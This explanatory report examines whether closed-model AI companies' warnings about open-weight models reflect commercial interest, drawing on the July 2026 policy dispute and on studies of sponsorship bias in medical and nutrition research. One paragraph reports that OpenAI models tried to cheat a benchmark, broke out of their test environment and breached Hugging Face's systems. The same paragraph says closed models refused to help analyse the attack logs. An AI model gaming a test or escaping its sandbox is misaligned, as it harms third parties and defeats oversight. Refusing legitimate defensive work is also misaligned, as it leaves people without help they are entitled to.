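# Commercial stakes and AI companies' safety research on open-weight models

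## What do closed-model companies stand to gain if open-weight models are judged dangerous?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares them to dials. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service. Anthropic's Claude and the main models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, including Kimi K3 from Beijing-based Moonshot AI.

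Companies that sell closed models also publish research and statements on the dangers of open-weight models, which compete with their products. Critics, including an adviser to the White House, have charged that these warnings serve the companies' commercial interests. The companies answer that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. Both claims can be true, and much of the debate in 2026 consisted of one side citing the commercial interests and the other citing the danger.

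### What a free rival does to the price

Closed-model companies earn money by selling access, by subscription or by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's filing to go public, put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A valuation that high depends on the expectation that customers will keep paying premium prices for years.

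A developer of open-weight models gives away what a closed-model company sells. It can still charge for convenience, since few customers own machines that could run a very large model. Moonshot's K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each. Moonshot therefore also runs K3 as a paid service, at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But once the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the same model, within the limits of the licence. Competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, because none of them has to earn back the cost of training. A closed-model company can then charge a premium over that price only if customers will pay for its better quality, reliability or service, and the premium shrinks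 as open-weight models catch up.

In July 2026, K3 put more price pressure on Anthropic than on OpenAI. The Decoder put the cost of a task on K3 at around $0.94, about half the cost on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but similar to the cost on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some business customers were already restless before K3 appeared. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating." An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* saw a similar threat from Nvidia, which can afford to offer open models cheaply because it makes its money on chips.

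If open-weight models are judged dangerous, closed-model companies could face less competition from them even without a ban. Government agencies might stop buying products built on open-weight models, and banks might avoid them rather than defend the choice to regulators. A testing law might require assurances that only closed-model developers can give, such as a promise to monitor for misuse after release. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with US government discussions, who described this kind of pressure as "slower and more durable" and cited procurement rules, threats of trade blacklisting and public campaigns aimed at US companies that use Chinese models.

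Closed-model companies would not necessarily gain. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that restrictions on open models could make AI more expensive to access and slow its adoption, which might reduce the leading companies' own margins. Alarm about dangerous models can also lead to restrictions on the companies that raise it. Axios reported that when the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer of 2026, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the government responded with export controls that forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

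### Having an interest and acting on it

A person or company has a conflict of interest when its other interests tend to make its judgment less reliable, whether or not it acts on them. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when hearing its case, even if the judge would have ruled the same way without the shares. Anthropic describes a tension of this sort in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026): as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

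Sponsorship bias is a systematic tendency for studies' results or conclusions to favour whoever paid for or ran them. It shows up only across many studies. A single finding that benefits its sponsor may be true, and to judge whether it is, a reader needs comparable work by people without the same stake. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check a finding, but it does not show that the finding is false.

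People on both sides of the open-weight debate overlook this distinction. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which supports open models, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that AI chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. But an executive who sincerely expected a catastrophe would lobby too. Nor does researchers' sincerity make their results reliable, since they can fully believe a study that their employer's interest has biased.

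### Why released weights are hard to make safe

The safety argument starts from the control a closed-model company keeps after it puts a model on sale. Its servers handle every request, so the company can refuse requests, scan for signs of misuse, suspend accounts, repair safeguards that users have bypassed, or withdraw the model. A developer that has released the weights can do none of this to the copies on other people's machines. It can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. The model's trained refusals, such as refusing to help with weapons, are stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, and a user with the weights can remove them by further training.

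Supporters of open models accept much of this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In a blog post quoted by Axios, Nvidia also acknowledged that people can weaken open models' safeguards or use the models for cyberattacks, but added that such risks "are not unique to open systems". The letter's signatories likewise argued that intruders can breach closed models and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

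The main disagreement is over whether wide access to models helps attackers or defenders more. An incident in July 2026 is a good example of how it can help defenders. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. The incident also shows how much damage a capable model can do, and the models responsible belonged to OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models.

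Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has offered biology as a counterexample. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. The two examples are compatible, because software companies can sometimes ship a repair within days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. The balance between attack and defence may therefore differ by type of harm.

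How much a release matters depends on its marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing if a library book explains it equally well. On 23 July 2026, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released a joint evaluation that placed K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. K3 would add little for an attacker who can already get past the safeguards on those stronger models. But an attacker stopped by those safeguards would otherwise have to rely on older open models and the public internet, and compared with those, K3 might add a good deal. Researchers can therefore report a large or a small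 danger for the same model, depending on the baseline they choose.

### The dispute of July 2026

The accusation that safety warnings serve the closed companies' business was already familiar when K3 appeared. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company bends public rules to its own advantage. A month later, the AI researcher Yann LeCun extended the accusation to the companies' research, with a remark about "dubious studies".

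Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and applications that users see. Axios cautioned at the time that early benchmarks might overstate the model's performance in everyday work. The day after the launch, Sacks, who had left his official post but still advised the president, used K3 to argue against controls that he blamed on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

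On 19 July Sacks went further, writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A day later Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that parts of the US administration had tried in 2025 to curb Chinese models. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off US access without a licence. The White House had considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials wary of regulation had blocked these plans, but they were now being revived because of K3. One source said that leading AI labs or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

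Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, praised open development and legitimate distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct, Axios reported. On 24 July, nearly 200 startups warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

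The industry letter appeared the same day with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Many of the signatories had their own commercial reasons to want open models. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also said openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because many outside researchers can examine an open model and repair its faults. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", treat distillation as a normal technique, and address unlawful copying with targeted legal remedies.

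OpenAI was not among the first signatories of Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but signed soon afterwards. TechRadar noted that Google and Anthropic were still absent at that point. Google signed over the weekend, and the August copy of the letter also lists Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

These late signatures make it harder to assume that closed-model companies share a single interest. OpenAI sells closed models but has also released an open-weight one, gpt-oss. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Such a company can favour openness for models it is willing to give away and still charge a premium for its best ones. Signing also required little, since the letter commits nobody to release anything. Around the same time, OpenAI was warning policymakers about distillation and asking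 for a national framework to evaluate new models, though its spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed over a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic backed a version that would require independent tests every six months, and OpenAI endorsed a milder version without them.

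Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, a danger that did not depend on whether the weights were open. His second fear was misuse, and he thought open models could be riskier in this respect. But he argued that stopping US businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He admitted that such a ban would shield US AI companies from competition and added that "that has never been my goal".

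He asked for three measures instead:

- The US should sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other workarounds.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei agreed with the signatories on access, competition and customer control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He also pointed to research on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. A day later, he amended the post to note that Anthropic had taken part in it.

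The admission confirms that a ban would have been worth money to companies like Anthropic. The motive is still unclear from the admission and the three measures, because each measure would also help the business. Chip controls slow Chinese rivals, and action on distillation protects the product that Kratsios said Moonshot had copied. Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too, but it would restrict open-weight developers more. If a test found a dangerous capability, a closed-model company could add filters to its service and still sell the model, while an open-weight developer might have to withhold the weights. All three measures also follow from the fears Amodei described, so someone with no shares in any AI company could hold the same views.

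Reports of private lobbying cast some doubt on Amodei's denial but don't quite contradict it. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. Amodei openly supports restrictions on Chinese companies, which differ from a ban on all open-weight models. The source who told Axios of repeated proposals for a ban named no company. The Decoder added that the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

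### What the government did next

The administration backed away from a ban after the outcry. Its framework for reviewing advanced models, which took shape in early August, relies on voluntary cooperation before release and, by its own terms, does not restrict open models afterward, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials left Chinese models to be addressed separately. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture later that month, Fortune (2026) reported.

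By mid-October the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. That may have changed by 21 October, when China's commerce ministry objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Congress was also considering narrower limits. One House bill would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, including software built on them, and a section of the Senate's defence bill would keep a list of Chinese developers out of the Department of Defense. Neither had become law when Zhou wrote, but a US software company that hopes to sell to the government might drop Chinese models anyway.

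Anthropic acted against distillation on its own. According to Zhou, it reported in October that new technical measures had cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent, and it acknowledged that the measures had also reduced its revenue and disrupted legitimate users.

The clearest policy change was on chips, the first of Amodei's requests. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced US chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement welcoming the rule from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the rule also puts more scrutiny on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad. Committees and officials had pressed for chip controls for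 their own reasons, and the timing does not show that Anthropic's advocacy produced the rule, but the commercial benefit is the same either way. By late November EconoTimes, in *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026), expected the limits to stretch the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer, which would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to hold on to their professional customers.

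## How much does company sponsorship shift results in medicine?

Medicine has enough comparable studies to measure sponsorship bias. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid for the trial, and trials of the same kind of drug tend to be similar. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) reports that researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence on trials since the mid-1990s.

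### The Cochrane review

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017, pools many of these comparisons. Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Lundh and colleagues searched medical databases for papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Their review covers 75 such papers, 27 more than an earlier edition. According to Sismondo, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

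The main results are risk ratios, which divide how often an outcome occurs in one group by how often it occurs in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (industry against other funding) | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
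| Favourable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded trials found that the drug works, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded trials found the same, with a confidence interval of about 59 to 69. For favourable conclusions, the same starting rate would give 67. The gap depends heavily on the assumed rate. If 20 of every 100 independent trials were favourable, the industry figure would be about 25, and if 75 were, it would be about 95.

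In the first example, 64 of every 100 industry-funded trials have favourable results, 14 more than with independent funding. If the trials were otherwise alike, the other 50 would have been favourable with independent funding too. Readers cannot tell from the ratio which of the 64 are the extra 14.

The evidence on harms is too limited to support a conclusion. The interval for the harms result runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry-funded studies might report reassuring results on harms about a third less often than other studies, or almost three times as often. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of this evidence very low, compared with moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) reports that the previous edition of their review found industry-sponsored studies less likely to report harms.

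The last row of the table covers whether a study's conclusions agree with its results. If they agreed in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of 100 industry-sponsored ones. Only six papers measured this, but the difference suggests that readers of a sponsored study should look at the results before the conclusions.

### A gap that quality scores miss

To judge whether a trial is well run, reviewers normally check how the researchers generated the random order that assigns patients to treatments, whether the staff who enrolled patients could foresee the next assignment, how many patients were lost to follow-up, and whether the researchers left out outcomes they had measured. They also check blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who is getting which treatment. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies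 on the first four checks. On blinding, industry-sponsored studies were more often rated at low risk of bias (risk ratio 1.25, 1.05 to 1.50).

Company-sponsored trials do as well as or better than other trials on checks for sloppy methods, yet they still report more favourable results. Readers therefore can't correct for sponsorship just by marking down sloppy trials. The checks take the trial's design as given, so they don't cover whether the company tested its drug against a weak comparator (the treatment or placebo used for comparison). They also don't cover whether the company left a second, disappointing trial unpublished, or whether the conclusion oversells the data.

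Sismondo argues that reviewers should therefore treat industry funding as a standard risk of bias in its own right, reasoning that there is no cause to think other funders tilt results in any consistent direction, so the gap must come from industry. That conclusion is premature, because companies may also choose better drugs to test. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024), a commentary, takes the opposite position.

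### Famous trials and the price of statins

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the abstract conclusions of the 600 most-cited trials of those years. Companies had at least partly funded 409 of the trials, and 364 of these (89%) concluded in favour of the sponsor's treatment. The share was 92.1% (279 of 303) for trials with only industry funding and about 80% (85 of 106) for trials that also had other funding.

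The apparent size of that difference depends on the measure. The risk ratio for a favourable conclusion is only about 1.15, but about 8% of trials with pure industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 20% of those with mixed funding. Siena and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4). Odds are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones, so the odds ratio is much larger than the risk ratio when almost every trial is favourable.

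All 409 trials had some company funding, so this comparison cannot show how their results would have differed from those of trials with none. Highly cited trials are also probably more likely to have succeeded, because doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a treatment that works. Siena and colleagues wrote that their results "do not necessarily prove industry bias". They were more worried about the trials without random assignment, where 90 of 92 favoured the sponsor, compared with 274 of the 317 randomised trials.

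Purely industry-funded trials made their full protocols available more often than the other trials in the sample (92% against 72%). But outsiders could almost never rerun the analysis of an industry-funded trial, because only one of the 303 had data that other researchers could already use, compared with 15 of the remaining 297 trials.

The starkest numbers come from economic analyses of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Health services want to know whether the benefit justifies the cost, so analysts build models that combine trial results with assumptions about prices, patients and the years ahead. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* (Catalá-López, Sanfélix-Gimeno and colleagues, 2013) collected 75 such analyses, 48 of them with industry sponsorship. Some analyses covered two groups of patients and so counted twice, for a total of 89 conclusions.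 None of the 54 sponsored conclusions was unfavourable or neutral, compared with 13 of the 35 others.

Nearly all of that gap concerned people who did not yet have heart disease:

| Patients | Unfavourable or neutral, industry-sponsored | Unfavourable or neutral, other |
|---|---|---|
| No heart or artery disease yet (primary prevention) | 0 of 24 | 11 of 19 |
| Existing disease (secondary prevention) | 0 of 30 | 2 of 16 |

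For patients with existing disease, statins prevent enough heart attacks that most analysts approved of them regardless of who funded the study, and chance could explain the small difference between sponsored and other studies. For healthy people, the benefit per patient is smaller, and the answer depends more on the analyst's assumptions. The cost estimates followed a similar pattern. For healthy people (primary prevention), 62% of the estimates in sponsored studies fell below $50,000 per year of life gained, compared with 22% in other studies. For patients with existing disease (secondary prevention), the figures were 91% and 69%. Some studies adjusted the years gained for quality of life. The 1,612 estimates came from only 75 studies, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be.

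This pattern is consistent with bias in judgement calls but does not prove it. The same pattern could appear if companies mainly commissioned analyses for the patients and countries where they already expected their drugs to be good value.

### A counterexample from animal research

Company-sponsored studies don't always report better results for the product than other studies do. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) expected to find larger effects in industry-sponsored work but found the reverse. They gathered 63 animal studies of statins and hardened arteries, mostly in rabbits and mice. Statins improved the measured outcomes by about 2.0 standard deviations on average in studies without industry money, compared with about 0.7 in studies with it. (A standard deviation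 measures how much animals in the same group vary.) The difference persisted when the researchers compared only studies with blinding, or only those that accounted for every animal.

Of the 19 studies with some industry money, 18 concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 studies with no industry money. The risk ratio was 1.26, close to Cochrane's figures for human trials, but the confidence interval was 0.99 to 1.60, so the difference could be due to chance. Yet only about half of the industry-linked studies with usable numbers had favourable results, compared with 72% of the others.

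Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's interest changes with the stage of research. Before human trials begin, a company that overestimates its drug may waste a lot of money testing it in people. Once trials are under way, a favourable result helps the company win approval and sell the drug. Alternatively, the independent studies may have inflated their results. Academic researchers also gain from striking results, and none of the 63 studies reported calculating in advance how many animals it needed. The comparison is limited because industry alone funded only three of the studies, and almost none of the studies that named a sponsor explained the sponsor's role. Even so, it gives reason not to treat non-industry research as a neutral baseline.

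### Innocent explanations

Companies could get more favourable results without any bias if the drugs they test are more likely to work. Human trials are expensive, so a company has a strong reason to drop weak candidates early, while a university researcher may test an old drug for a new use with little evidence that it will work.

Companies might also run larger trials. Suppose 50% of patients improve on a drug and 40% on a placebo. By the usual statistical standard, a trial with 100 patients in each group would detect that difference only about 30% of the time, while one with 400 in each group would detect it about 80% of the time. Sponsors who could afford more patients would then get "favourable" results more often, even if everyone reported honestly. Experience might help as well. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* points out that specialised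 contractors run many drug trials and often have more practice and better safeguards than academic centres.

The evidence on whether company-funded trials are larger is mixed. Among the most-cited trials, companies were the sole funders of 41% of the smallest third, 58% of the middle third and 52% of the largest third, which gives the size explanation some support. But a survey by Hughes and colleagues of trials in three major journals, summarised in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, found that industry-funded trials had fewer participants. These trials also compared the drug with a placebo more often and relied more on surrogate outcomes, such as blood test results instead of heart attacks. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, a review of 157 trials from 2018 to 2020, also found that industry-funded trials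 more often used a placebo or no comparator. A placebo is easier to beat than a good existing drug, though it can be the right comparator and regulators often want one.

### Holding the drug constant

To separate better drugs from biased testing, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same antidepressant or antipsychotic against the same comparator but had different funders. In trials sponsored by the manufacturer of the antidepressant paroxetine, on average 47% of patients responded on paroxetine and 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship gap for paroxetine and placebo is the difference between these two advantages, 14 points.

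Oostrom found that, across 509 published trials, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's advantage over the least effective treatment in its trial. That is about 49% of the average advantage, 0.35, and it compares the same drug with and without its manufacturer's involvement. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored even if an author had only declared a tie to its maker, but excluding those cases reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.15.

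Oostrom's data partly support the innocent explanation, since companies did fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities did. But companies also tested them against weaker comparators, which is harder to call innocent. Both practices widen the gap in a simple comparison of industry and non-industry trials, and Cochrane's ratios do not correct for them. Neither practice can explain a gap that remains between trials testing the same drug against the same comparator.

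Trial size does not explain the gap either. Among trials comparing the same two drugs, sponsored and unsponsored trials were similar in number of patients, length, dose and how ill the patients were at the start. Adjusting for these and a few other features lowered the estimate only from 0.17 to 0.16. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, though, and adjusting for the time since a drug's approval reduced the gap to 0.14. Unrecorded differences, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could still matter.

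Much of the remaining gap seems to come from trials that were never published in a journal. Oostrom had results from 77 such trials, and adding them to the analysis shrank the gap by about 20%. Good results raised the chance of publication much more for sponsored drugs than for unsponsored ones. Many more trials have probably gone unreported, and if they resemble the known unpublished ones, the full record would shrink the gap by 50% to 90%, though this estimate depends on strong assumptions about trials nobody can see. The gap also narrowed after medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005, as one would expect if missing trials were a main cause. This evidence doesn't imply that any particular published trial was badly run.

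Psychiatric drugs may be unusual, since their effects are modest and doctors measure them by rating patients' symptoms. Comparisons across medicine show a smaller and less certain effect of sponsorship. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines trials of similar treatments for the same condition, so comparing funders within each one removes many of the differences in what companies choose to study. The researchers divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others, so a result below 1 means the commercial trials showed larger benefits. The overall result was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is consistent with no effect. *Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea,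 2018) also found no evidence that industry-funded trials in intensive care had more favourable results.

A larger project suggests a modest effect. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled data on 4,936 trials for *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The full database lacks funding sources for 35% of its trials, which limits what it can settle.

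In the 2023 analysis, exaggeration was most clearly linked to the funder's control over the trial. When researchers had looked only at whether a trial had commercial funding, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), with no sign of exaggeration. When they had looked at whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial, the ratio was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), which means that trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated benefits by about 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this split in advance but still wanted other researchers to confirm the finding.

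According to Sismondo, drug companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials, even when the listed authors include academics. An AI company whose own staff design, run and write up a safety study has at least as much control over it.

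## What happens when a company studies a rival's product, or the harms of its own?

Most of the medical evidence concerns companies testing whether their own drugs work. A closed-model company that reports on the dangers of open-weight models is studying competing products and stands to gain commercially from finding harm, so the Cochrane figures cannot be assumed to apply to its research.

| What the company studies | What it would prefer to find | Likely error if the interest biases the work |
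|---|---|---|
| Benefits of its own product | Large benefits | Overstated benefits |
| Harms of its own product | Little harm | Understated harm |
| Harms of a rival's product | Serious harm | Overstated harm |

These predictions are based on the company's interest, which can be more complicated than it looks, as the animal studies of statins showed. The evidence is also very uneven, because researchers have studied companies' work on their own products for decades but have rarely looked at what companies publish about the hazards of competitors' products.

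### Harms of a company's own product

The largest gap comes from tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Trained assessors rated each review's quality and conclusion without knowing who wrote it. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author had received industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

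Of the 31 reviews by affiliated authors, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75. The risk ratio is about 7, compared with 1.34 for favourable conclusions in the Cochrane review. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88 (16 to 477).

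Health authorities now agree that passive smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease. By that standard, 39 of the reviews were wrong, and authors with industry ties wrote 29 of them. The study does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. That distinction would have mattered little to someone reading the reviews in 1995, since affiliation was a good guide to a review's conclusion either way.

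The gap was less extreme in research on soft drinks, juice and milk. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) reviewed 206 articles on the health effects of these drinks in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*. Two of the researchers judged the conclusions without knowing who had funded the work, and a third classified the funders without knowing the conclusions. The difference was clearest in the 35 experiments that tested a drink on people or human tissue. None of the 16 with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 with no industry funding. These counts come from Katan's (2007) commentary on the study, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*

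Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high when industry was the only funder, but the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 46. The study also mixes benefits with harms, so a "favourable" conclusion could mean that milk strengthened bones or that a soft drink did not cause the expected weight gain.

A gap like this does not show which side is right. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, cite an analysis of the studies that European regulators used to reassess aspartame, an artificial sweetener. Industry had sponsored 97% of the studies that reported no harm and none of those that indicated possible harm. The European Food Safety Authority nevertheless concluded in 2013 that aspartame was safe at permitted intakes. Research on passive smoking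 was split in a similar way, and in that case the industry's side turned out to be wrong.

### Two companies' drugs in one trial

When a company tests its own drug against a competitor's, it gains if its own does well and if the competitor's does badly. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined such trials of newer antipsychotics, which are drugs for schizophrenia. They found 42 reports, 33 of them funded by companies, and could use the abstracts of 30. They replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", removed the doses, and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed every time, and chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts. Among the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, they chose it in 19.

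Trials comparing the same two drugs tended to reach opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer paid for the trial. Two drugs cannot each be better than the other overall, so this weakens the most common innocent explanation for sponsorship gaps, that companies test better drugs. But one drug may control symptoms well while the other causes less weight gain, and each manufacturer can design a trial around its own drug's strength.

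Some of the differences could affect how harmful the rival's drug appeared. Trials sponsored by risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams a day or less, while competitors' trials consistently used more, in some cases up to 12. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that doses above about 8 milligrams caused more movement problems, such as tremor and stiffness, without working any better. A competitor could therefore measure risperidone's side effects accurately and still lead doctors to think the drug was more harmful at normal doses than it was. Heres and colleagues did not accuse the sponsors of setting out to mislead. They cautioned that the earliest trials probably came before this evidence, that most of the problems they identified were subtle, and that they could not prove that any of them had changed a result.

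They also criticised the abstract of a trial comparing quetiapine with risperidone. It described in detail a difference in movement problems that favoured the sponsor's drug, quetiapine, but did not say whether quetiapine's disadvantages were statistically significant. A later trial of the same drugs, by Zhong and Sweitzer (2006) of quetiapine's manufacturer, AstraZeneca, reported results favouring each drug. Movement problems affected 22% of patients on risperidone and 13% on quetiapine, while sleepiness affected 26% on quetiapine and 20% on risperidone. It also found that risperidone raised levels of the hormone prolactin and quetiapine did not. This finding about a competitor's drug was commercially useful, and it was sound. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* lists risperidone as one of two drugs in the class that substantially raise prolactin.

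### Competitors' money and diet drinks

In head-to-head trials, praise for the sponsor's drug cannot be separated from criticism of the competitor's. Mandrioli and colleagues came closer to isolating the criticism. They examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight, and treated the sugar and bottled-water industries as competitors of sweetener makers.

| Who funded the review | Reviews | Concluded against diet drinks |
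|---|---|---|
| Sweetener industry | 4 | 0 |
| Competitors (sugar or water) | 4 | 4 |
| No declared industry funding | 23 | 8 |

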